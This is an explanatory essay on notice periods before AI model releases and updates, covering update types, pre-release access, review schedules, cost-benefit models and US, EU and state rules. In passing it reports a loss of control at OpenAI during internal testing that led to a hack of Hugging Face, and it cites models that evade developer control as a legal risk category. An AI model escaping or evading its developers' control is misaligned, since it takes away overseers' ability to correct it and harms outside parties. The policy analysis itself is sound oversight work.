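# Notice periods before AI model changes, and what they do for safety review

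## What a notice period is and which model changes it can cover

A notice period is the time between when a developer tells others that it will release or change an AI model and when it does so. The developer may notify a government office, outside testers, a business that has built a product on the model, or the public. The usual purpose is safety review, in which people outside the company examine the model, or at least prepare for it, before it reaches users. Customers also want notice because the change may break their own software.

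The length of a notice period matters less if it is unclear which changes trigger the period or what the recipient may do during it.

### The parts of a deployed system

Several components of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude contribute to every answer, and the developer can change each one separately.

The weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns one text into another. Developers change them by training further, by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or by quantization (storing the numbers less precisely so that the model costs less to run). The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can change by editing the text. Filters, often smaller models called classifiers, screen users' messages and the model's answers. Developers can retrain them or adjust how strict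 they are. Tools let the model search the web, run code or edit files. Routing software decides which version of the model handles a request and on which machines.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes three layers. The "model layer" covers changes to the weights, and the "system layer" covers changes to prompts, filters, tools and routing. The "surface layer" covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model. Abraham and Bucknall read current governance frameworks as applying mainly to the weights, although many changes happen elsewhere. The same weights can behave differently depending on the system around them. For example, Microsoft's hosting service Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks.

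Tools can change too. In September 2026, Google replaced one preview version of its Antigravity agent with another. For customers who ran the agent's tools on their own machines, the parameters followed a new naming style and file edits worked by a different method.

A model update is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour, whether to the weights, system prompt, filters, tools or routing. This definition is deliberately broad and includes changes that no notice period could cover, because a developer can give notice only of changes it knows it is about to make. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which routing errors at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests while the API stayed the same. Anthropic had not planned those errors, so it could not have announced them in advance.

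A silent update is a change to a deployed model's behaviour without public disclosure, a new version number or a new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall at one point treat public documentation, versioning information or re-evaluation as enough to make an update no longer silent, but they use a stricter test when scoring companies, which requires the disclosure to tie the change to a named version and a date.

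### Notice, access, approval and disclosure

People often run together four arrangements that leave outsiders with very different powers.

Notice gives the recipient a date and perhaps a description of the model, but an outside party also needs pre-release access to test the model before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and time to work on it. With "black-box" access, a tester can only put questions to the model and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the chance to train it further on the tester's own data, and "white-box" access opens the internals fully. A developer could give a tester two months of notice but only black-box access.

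An approval requirement bars a release until someone outside the developer agrees to it. Testers can have full access to a model without having this power, so they may find and report a serious fault and still see the release go ahead. Disclosure on the day of release, for example in a changelog or a system card (the developer's published safety report on a model), informs outsiders when users already have the model.

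The current American arrangement allows for government access to some models without requiring government approval. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for voluntary government access to a "covered frontier model" and creates no licensing requirement. A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set with a classified benchmark.

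In practice, the distinction between notice and approval can be unclear. Three weeks after the order, Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A developer that agrees to such a request faces something close to an approval requirement, even if no rule compels it to agree.

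Some proposals would put a power to block releases into law. Anthropic wrote to California's governor in October 2026 that officials should be able to ask a court to stop the release of a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. This is weaker than an approval requirement as defined above, because the developer can release the model without waiting for permission unless officials act and a judge agrees with them.

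### Who receives notice, and what they can do with it

A government can use notice to protect things the developer doesn't control. Officials who know that a model with strong hacking skills will arrive in a month can patch their own systems and warn hospitals, banks and utilities. They can also test the model if they have enough staff and money. The American office for such testing is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader. Its size may limit how many models it can examine at once, however much notice it receives.

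Notice without access is of little use to outside evaluators. They can book staff and computing time and prepare their tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that they must then wait for the commercial product, where safeguards can hide the model's capabilities and request limits can prevent statistically sound results. They also cannot find a dangerous ability before the public has access to the model.

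A business customer can also test its own application against the new model and rewrite its prompts, staying on the old version while it does so. Chishti and colleagues describe a system in which the customer writes down what the model must do (for instance, produce every data file in a valid format), tests for each kind of risk separately, and uses a "compatibility gate" to hold back any new version that fails. The gate needs an old version to fall back on. If the provider swaps the model behind an unchanged name, the customer has already adopted the update by the time its tests run.

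Customers in that position may not know that anything happened. In August 2026, one of them asked on Google's developer forum why gemini-3.1-pro-preview's ratings of the same kind of short audio clips had become less consistent, although the settings had stayed the same since April (*Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, 2026). The post does not prove that Google changed anything, because language models vary from one run to the next. Without notice, a customer has no good way of telling this ordinary variation from a replaced model.

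Most notice to customers is about retiring an old model rather than launching a new one. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' for specialised variants, which gives customers time to plan a migration. But OpenAI's promise doesn't set a minimum notice period before a new model launches, so it does little for safety review.

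The public usually gets the least notice and can do the least with it. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would remove o3 from the service after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30. Users could finish their work or object, but they could not test the replacement models for dangerous capabilities, and few would know how.

### One update, day by day

Suppose a developer plans to release an improved model and gives outside reviewers 30 days' notice and pre-release access. The schedule below is invented, and a real one could be looser or tighter. Day 0 is a Monday.

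| Days | What happens | Days of outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The developer freezes the candidate: nobody may alter the weights, prompt or filters any further | 0 |
| 0–4 | The developer sends notice; reviewers sign confidentiality terms, receive accounts and connect their test software | 0 |
| 5–16 | Reviewers test the candidate | 12 |
| 17–18 | Reviewers write up and report a serious fault | 0 |
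| 19–24 | The developer retrains the model and adjusts a filter | 0 |
| 25–28 | Reviewers test the fixed version | 4 |
| 29 | The developer weighs the results and decides | 0 |
| 30 | Release | – |

The review window is the part of the notice period in which reviewers can test the model. Here it is 16 of the 30 days, and only ten of those are working days. Automated tests can run through a weekend, but people have to read the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The whole notice period in the table contains 22 working days, so a developer that allowed 20 for testing would have two left for setting up accounts, reporting, fixing and deciding.

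Reviewers also have only four days, two of them working days, to test the version that people will use. Their earlier 12 days of testing were on a model that has since changed, and retraining to remove one fault can introduce another. If they had found nothing, they could have kept testing until day 28, so testing time shrinks most when reviewers find something worth fixing. The developer could save four days by skipping the retest, but it would then release a version that no outsider has examined. It could also send its notice before freezing the candidate, but then some of the 30 days would pass before there was a finished model to test.

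A different worry at the final step is that the files released on day 30 may not be the ones the reviewers tested. Someone with legitimate access could change, leak or release a system without authority, a risk known as an insider threat. One defence is a checksum, or hash, which is a short value that a program computes from a file. If the hash is cryptographic, any change to the file can be detected. Staged checksum validation compares the file's hash with the approved value at each hand-over between testing and deployment. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies every deployed version by such a hash, so a customer can later confirm that it is still using the version it tested.

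Many developers would also not give the new model to everyone on day 30. They would use a staged rollout, releasing it to a small share of users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. The notice period ends when the first user receives the model, because the change is then in effect for that user.

### Three hard cases

Adding one line to a system prompt, such as "Use British spelling" or "Do not refuse questions about laboratory methods", is a model update under the broad definition, but a checksum of the weights would not reveal it. The concept of a material change distinguishes between these two additions. A change is material if it is large enough, under a stated test, to trigger notice or renewed review, so whether either line qualifies depends on the test.

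Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. Any change to a component such as the system prompt would go into a disclosure log. A measurable shift in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. The spelling line would probably need only a log entry, while the laboratory line could well require all three. The EU AI Act has a coarser test for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a "substantial modification" is one that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

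Ferrario and Hatherley also argue against telling everyone about every change, because users will miss the ones that matter. A doctor in the middle of acute care has no time to read update notes. That seems right for users but much less so for reviewers, whose job is to read them. Any threshold for notice is difficult to apply because someone must run the system with and without the new line to find out which side it falls on, even if the change turns out to need no notice.

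An urgent security fix should have a notice period close to zero, with disclosure and outside testing afterwards, even though it is plainly a model update and may well be a material one. If attackers have found wording that gets past a filter, and the developer has a better filter ready, 30 days' notice means 30 more days of attacks, and a detailed notice might teach the trick to others. OpenAI's retirement policy has a similar exception for cases where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The weakness of such exceptions is that the developer usually decides what is urgent. A narrower exception would cover only changes that fix a known vulnerability, and would set a deadline for reporting them.

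Governments can also require fast changes. According to CNA, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to immediately restrict foreign access to two of its models. This changed who could use the models but not how they behaved, so it was not a model update.

The last case is a new model under an old name. Some of the model names that customers put into their programs are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model at any time. Google Cloud's *model versions* documentation describes an auto-updated alias that moves to each new stable version without any action by the customer. Abraham and Bucknall traced the alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Each replacement of the underlying model is a model update, possibly a very large one, even though the customer's code hasn't changed. A rule that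 required notice only for new product names would miss all of these updates.

A company can disclose such a replacement. In a *Changelog* entry dated November 24, 2026, OpenAI said that it had updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" and would keep doing so regularly. It gave no dates for future updates, so this warning is not a notice period in any useful sense. The update might even count as silent under Abraham and Bucknall's stricter test, because the entry itself gives a date but no identifier for the new version. In the same entry, OpenAI recommended that customers use its GPT-6.2 models for finished products and keep "chat-latest" for trying out improvements.

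## The argument for advance notice and the costs of waiting

The case for advance notice rests on four claims. A developer knows more about its new model than anyone outside the company. Some releases can't be undone. Developers are more likely to act on faults that reviewers report before launch than after it. The people who defend computer systems need time to patch them before attackers get the same model.

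All four claims are at least partly true, but each faces a serious objection. The critics also disagree with one another. Some think notice comes too late to help, and others think it gives governments too much power.

### What the developer knows

Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments used to learn about new frontier models when a company announced them, unless the company had chosen to tell officials earlier. He adds that people often discover what a system can do only after training or even deploying it. A government that first hears of a model at launch has no time to prepare.

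Much of the developer's advantage is simply that it can run the model and nobody else can, and only pre-release access reduces that.

The developer also has the advantage of deciding what to call a change. If a rule requires notice only for new models, a company can ship a large improvement as a series of "minor" updates. A rule that covers every update gives the company a reason to save up dozens of changes for one release, so that it has to give notice only once. Reviewers then struggle to tell which change caused a fault, and users wait longer for useful fixes.

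Updates can greatly improve a model after its first release. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that draws on research by the nonprofit Future Society, examines 143 updates from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. These gains aren't evidence that anyone mislabelled an update.

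### Irreversible releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot get the copies back. Commey (2026) accounts for this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which compares release policies by adding up each policy's benefits minus its harms over time, then subtracting a one-off loss for irreversible damage. In the baseline, that loss is 0.38 units for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for open weights with few restrictions, and zero for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The numbers are illustrative, but the ordering seems right.

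A developer can withdraw a hosted model. For example, when US export controls were applied to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, access stopped on June 12 and resumed on July 1, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Withdrawal doesn't undo what people did with the model in the meantime, so a hosted release can still cause permanent harm. Even so, irreversibility is a much better argument for a long notice period before releasing open weights than before a routine chatbot update.

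A more awkward objection is that harm can happen before any release. Companies use new models internally first, so a notice period that counts back from the launch date may begin after months of internal use. The loss of control at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, happened during internal testing. Someone could also steal a model's weights before launch. In 2024 Belfield judged that no company had yet reached the level of security that would probably stop organised criminals or malicious insiders.

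Belfield proposes requiring notice before a large training run as well as before release. Officials would then know about the model before the company could use it. But they would have no model to test before training, so they could examine only the security arrangements and the developer's predictions. Notice before the first wide internal use would give them a finished model to test, though the company would have to decide, and admit, when internal testing had become internal use.

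### Leverage before launch

Before launch, a developer that learns of a serious fault can retrain the model and lose only time. After launch, customers have built products on the model, and withdrawing it is expensive and embarrassing. Earlier findings therefore probably carry more weight with the developer, although this conclusion is inferred from incentives rather than measured.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that each laboratory publish how long it took to build a system and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was set beforehand. The laboratory would also publish, in advance, a rule for what must be complete before the next major step. The aim is to avoid "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems of the last one. An ordinary 30-day notice period ends whether or not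 the reviewers have finished, but under this rule an unfinished review would delay the release. The developer would therefore be imposing something like an approval requirement on itself.

Critics of government review worry that officials could gain the same leverage. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) welcomes the American order's voluntary approach but thinks that a review built on classified benchmarks can "grow teeth later". In his view, a future administration might use it to press developers about lawful content or to slow down tools that defenders need. He cites the precedent of the 1990s, when the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access, and restricted exports of encryption software.

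Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains how a voluntary review could become a requirement in practice without a licensing law. The large developers sell to the federal government or want to. An agency could begin by giving bidders a better score if their models had gone through the review. Later it could require the review, and its contractors would require it of their own suppliers. Her main precedent is FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and was eventually written into law.

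The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The institute objects that no published threshold limits this power, and that officials need not give reasons that a company could challenge in court.

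Supporters of review don't really dispute that notice tends to lead to stronger requirements. Belfield himself describes how notice before training could become a compulsory risk assessment and then prior approval, and how sharing test results could lead to regulators deciding on release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) welcomes the American order partly because its benchmark provides the groundwork that a workable mandatory system would need. The disagreement is therefore about whether the stronger system would be a bad one, which depends a good deal on whether its thresholds are public and its decisions can be appealed.

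Anthropic's proposal for court-ordered blocks, which also appears in a draft federal bill, is meant to meet those conditions. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the bill would let a federal judge halt a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The bill would leave most serious faults to the developer's discretion, and Anthropic, which wrote the draft, is one of the companies it would regulate.

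### Who can afford to wait

Stout also worries that review will become a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies can get through. The American process gives this worry some support. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House showed its review framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for the framework's publication.

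Belfield would reply that rules for frontier models affect only a handful of very rich companies, for whom compliance is a small part of development costs. He made that argument for a rule based on the computing power used in training. It works less well for a rule based on a secret capability threshold, because a smaller developer cannot tell whether the rule covers its model.

Publishing the rules would remove much of this disadvantage, but the delay would still hurt some companies more than others. A large developer can keep selling its old model while it waits, whereas a start-up with one product may have nothing else to sell.

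### Time to patch

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a model with strong hacking skills as a race. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Each side makes one attempt a week at its next step, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

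With the success rates assigned to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker working on one flaw needs about seven weeks on average. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, and full installation takes another nine. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly 12 weeks and the defender usually ships a patch first. In the full simulation, a head start for defenders reduced the frequency of attacks by just under a quarter.

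The best head start was 12 weeks with one vulnerability and 24 weeks with two, well beyond the 30 days in the American order. Those lengths deserve little trust, because the success rates came from five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and the researchers picked a penalty for delay from the range where the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. A real case they cite is better evidence. Mozilla reportedly used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This case is also evidence against Stout's claim that models improve at finding vulnerabilities only in small steps.

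Mozilla had access to the model, however, and defenders who receive only a date could not do the same.

Commey gives the strongest reply to the whole argument. Waiting keeps a capability from attackers only if they can't get it elsewhere, by stealing weights, imitating a hosted model or using a foreign one. A head start works if the chosen defenders deploy their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ per year and attackers find substitutes at rate λ, the chance of success in a window of t years is

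μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

With Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), the chance is about 9% with a 14-day window, 18% with 30 days and 42% with 90 days. It never exceeds 72%, however long the window. If defenders are slow and attackers quick (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), the chance is only 11% with a full year, and waiting longer adds almost nothing. Every defender outside the chosen group also has to wait during the window.

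These rates are assumptions, and the best policy changes with them. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a head start for defenders came out best in 31.3% of cases and immediate release of the weights with safeguards in 43.6%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. But they suggest that someone who wants a long window should first find out how quickly defenders deploy protection and how soon attackers will have an alternative.

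Waiting also delays repairs to the AI model, which is a reason to exempt urgent fixes. In the Future Society's sample, only 4.8% of updates, or about seven out of 143, were mainly about safety and security, so a notice rule that exempted all of them would still cover nearly all updates.

### What a day of waiting is worth

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. It is illustrative: all the numbers are invented. The value of waiting t days is

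V(t) = PqH(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − ct

P is the chance that a serious fault exists and reviewers can find it. q is the chance that a finding leads to a fix, including patches that defenders make to their own systems. H is the harm that the fix prevents, and c is the loss from each day of delay. τ (tau) is the number of days reviewers need for a 63% chance of finding a fault that they are able to find.

If P is 10%, q is 50% and H is 1,000 units, a review can be worth at most PqH, or 50 units. With τ at 20 days, the first day of review is worth about 2.5 units, and each later day is worth a little less than the one before. Waiting makes sense until the value of another day falls below c, the loss from a day's delay, which happens at t = τ × ln(PqH/(cτ)).

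| Notice period | Net value if a day costs 1 | Net value if a day costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11.2 | 21.7 |
| 30 days | 8.8 | 31.3 |
| 90 days | −40.6 | 26.9 |
| Best length | 11.7 (at 18 days) | 33.5 (at 46 days) |

If each day of delay causes a large loss, 14 days is the best of the three periods, and 90 days is much worse than no notice. If the loss is small, 30 days is best. The best period depends on the ratio of PqH to c, which is the number of days of delay a complete review would be worth. Thirty days beats 14 when that ratio is above about 59, and 90 beats 30 only when it is above about 283. Differing estimates of this ratio explain much of the disagreement over notice periods. Someone who thinks a bad release could be a catastrophe will put H a hundred times higher, and 90 days is then clearly best. Someone who expects reviewers to find mostly minor faults will want 14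 days' notice or none.

If q is zero, the first term disappears and every day of notice has drawbacks but no benefit. This would be the case if reviewers report to a developer that does not intend to move its launch date, and nobody else can act on their findings. More notice would not help these reviewers, but obliging the developer to respond to their findings might.

Slow review isn't always a reason for longer notice. If each day of delay subtracts 1 from the net value and τ is 60 days, even the first day of review adds less than 1, so the best notice period is zero. If τ falls to 5 days, the best period is 11 or 12 days and its net value nearly triples, from 11.7 to 33.5. In this model, paying for faster testing helps both the developer and the reviewers, whereas a longer wait puts their interests in conflict.

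The ranking depends heavily on the formula's assumptions. One is that testing starts on the first day. If accounts and paperwork take up the first five days, and each day of delay counts as a loss of 1, 30 days' notice scores higher than 14 (5.7 against 4.1). Another is that the early days are the most productive. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious vulnerabilities but usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. If the dangerous faults are the subtle ones, the first two weeks may be worth very little compared with the following month. The formula also leaves out mistaken all-clears, although *Who Can Say No?* points out that a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

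### Which changes should trigger notice

A notice rule delays every update it covers, so the choice of which updates trigger it matters as much as the length of the notice period. The main options are to sort updates by type, measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, or apply a legal test of whether the change is material.

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes sorting updates by type. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or take a model to new platforms would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. Rules would encourage safety improvements and not put them through the same hurdles. The proposal comes from outside contributors and is not OECD policy. It concerns risk assessment more than notice, but the same categories could be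 used to decide which updates have to wait.

Notice rules would cover many updates. The article classes 61.1% of the updates in its sample as potentially raising systemic risk, through new features, stronger capabilities or wider deployment. That is about 87 updates in 16 months, or roughly one a month for each of the five developers. With 30 days' notice for each, an average developer would have one under review nearly all the time. This category is also too broad for safety review, since its examples include an iPhone app for Google's Gemini. Such an app may matter to regulators who worry about how many people depend on a chatbot, but it doesn't improve the model's dangerous capabilities, such as hacking.

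One argument starts from "update opacity", a problem for users that occurs when even experts can't say why an updated system gives a different answer to the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a hospital system that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them or keep monitoring them. The provider retrains it after a change to the hospital's scanners. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors had learned when to trust it, and some of what they learned is now wrong. Leaving the system unchanged wouldn't solve this, because it would then work poorly with the new scanners.

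Their solution is a threshold. The provider keeps a list of measurements of how the system behaves, such as its accuracy, its stability and its results for particular groups. It compares the measurements after each update with those at the time of deployment, and tells users if the difference is larger than a set amount:

disclose if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold.

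Because each update is compared with the original deployment, a developer can't avoid telling users about a large change by splitting it into small ones. Suppose the threshold is five percentage points and each update moves the refusal rate by one point in the same direction. Each update looks minor compared with the one before it, but the sixth brings the total change above the threshold. The rule deals well with "minor" updates, but it is designed for telling users about a change when it happens. To give advance notice, the developer would have to run the comparison on the candidate model before release, which Ferrario and Hatherley say engineering teams often do already.

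The rule can also miss changes that nobody measures. If the list leaves out results for elderly patients, the stroke update goes unnoticed. A list that covers only accuracy and refusals won't show a new ability to design malware.

A material-change test leaves more to judgment. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes one for government agencies that use AI in their decisions. If an update in effect amends the rule that the system applies, the agency would have to go through a legal process, as it would if it had rewritten the rule itself. For example, if an agency's model starts to reject disability claims that the old version would have accepted, the change is material even if nobody has added a feature. The test is attractive because it ties materiality to consequences for people. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't know what rule each customer applies,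 so the test suits agencies better than developers.

Caputo also gives a reason to keep any such process short. American agencies have accumulated so many procedures that changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years and involved 700,000 public comments.

Ferrario and Hatherley explain that changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a "substantial modification" under the EU's test if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment. A developer could avoid some waiting by using a similar arrangement for routine updates, agreeing limits with reviewers once and giving notice only when it wants to go beyond them.

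These tests would not all treat the stroke update the same way. It adds no feature and slightly improves accuracy, so it would probably count as minor in the scheme on the OECD's site. It would not be a substantial modification under EU law either, since it stays within what the original assessment allowed. Only the measured threshold would require disclosure. Adding web search to a chatbot, by contrast, could require a full risk assessment under the OECD-site scheme but trigger no alert under the measured threshold if all the measurements stayed the same.

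For safety review, it would probably be most useful to combine a measured comparison against the last version that outsiders tested with automatic notice for new tools and any weakening of safeguards. The developer would then have less freedom to choose how to label a change, though it would regain much of that freedom if it alone decided what to measure.

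## What laws, orders and codes require before a model changes

None of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or China guarantees outside reviewers a fixed number of days with a model before its release. Most require a document that the developer can publish or hand over on release day. An American executive order provides for voluntary access before release, for at most 30 days.

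### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Under the text the White House published, agencies had 60 days to design a framework that would let developers give the government access to a covered frontier model "for a period of up to 30 days" before its planned release to "other trusted partners".

Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gives officials a model on Monday and its partners the same model on Friday has still taken part. The window also ends when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, notes that public release typically follows the partner stage, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order doesn't set a length for that stage. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity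 and Frontier Model Framework*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the order also doesn't define "trusted partners". Developers and officials are supposed to choose the partners together, however.

For patching, the partner stage is probably the more important of the two. Government staff can start work on their own systems during the 30 days, but a bank that joins as a trusted partner normally can't use the model until those days are over. The developer decides how long the bank then has before attackers can buy access. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

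The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, after consulting other officials. Agencies had until August 1 to set the threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Because the benchmark is classified, Latham & Watkins expects that developers of models with strong cyber skills will have to ask the government whether their models are covered. They can ask while a model is under development, so officials may hear about it months before any 30-day window opens. This early contact could be more useful to the government than the window, but the order sets no date for it.

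The order doesn't address updates. A developer might release a covered model in March, then in May give it a improved tool for running code that makes it better at hacking. The order doesn't specify whether the May change requires another period of access. Such an update could also push a model over the threshold after it fell below it at launch. The agencies' framework may cover these cases.

The order gives officials no power to delay a release, even if they find a serious fault. They may share their benchmark assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or permit. That limit applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Officials keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls they applied to two of Anthropic's models ten days after the signing.

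Access also creates a risk for the developer, because a government tester could leak or misuse the model. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but it doesn't specify measures such as background checks or logs of who used the model. These requirements cover the government's handling of the model, and don't require the developer to control its own staff or to check that the files it releases are the ones officials tested. A developer whose model leaked would have to sue under a contract or another law, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

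Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* reports that in May Trump abandoned an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days, and Fenwick also describes a cut from 90 days to 30. Ninety days contain about 64 working days, enough for a full round of testing, repairs and a retest, which the 30-day schedule had no room for. Both periods are voluntary, so the cut took away no guaranteed time, but it lowered the number officials can cite when they ask a developer to wait.

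The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves out the 30-day wait and presents early access mainly as a way for trusted partners to strengthen their security.

### The EU's two-week deadline and its code of practice

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the Act's condition for "systemic risk", or after the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This deadline concerns how the EU classifies the model and does not depend on the launch date, so it is not a notice period before release.

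This notification can still arrive long before release. A provider that books enough computing power for 3 × 10²⁵ operations knows from the start that it will pass the threshold, so its two weeks to notify the Commission begin before there is a finished model to test. The Commission then learns that a large model is coming, but not necessarily what it will be able to do or when it will launch. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and Article 52 does not require it to delay the release until the Commission answers.

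Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training after launch does not usually create a new model that requires notification.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. They agree to give the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they place the model on the market. The report covers the model, the developer's assessment of its risks and the safeguards. A company can comply by sending the report on launch day. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can send a shorter interim report then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

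Under the code, a signatory must revise its report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. More training, new tools or a serious incident could all do this. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment and the revised report before making the change available. It must then give the AI Office the revised report within five business days of confirming the revision.

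For example, a company could confirm its revised report on a Thursday, release the updated model on Friday and send the report the following Thursday. The rule would have required the company to do its safety work before the release, but the AI Office would first read about that work six days after users got the update.

Smaller changes may not trigger a revision, but under the code a company still updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for instance if the model hasn't changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. At the pace of the Future Society's sample, one developer could make about six potentially risky updates between two routine reports.

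Receiving a report doesn't allow the AI Office to test the model. Signatories also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Act itself gives the Commission stronger powers to demand access to a model for evaluation and to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission could use these powers to stop a dangerous model, but the Act doesn't set aside time before launch for it to do so.

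### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe the role outside evaluators played in them. An ordinary system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The leading companies mostly published such reports already, and the law made them mandatory without requiring them any earlier.

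The same duty applies to "a substantially modified version" of an existing model, a phrase the law doesn't define. A heavily retrained model would presumably qualify, but a new system prompt or a weaker filter might not, since neither changes the model's weights.

A different part of SB 53 may give officials more warning. The largest developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A model could appear in these summaries before its release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither requirement gives officials access to the model. The law doesn't let officials block a release, though the attorney general can seek penalties from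 a company that violates it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators first passed would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was something like a release standard, although developers would have judged their own models against it and needed no one else's approval before deployment. The final version dropped the ban and largely follows California's approach, including a transparency report by the time of deployment, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

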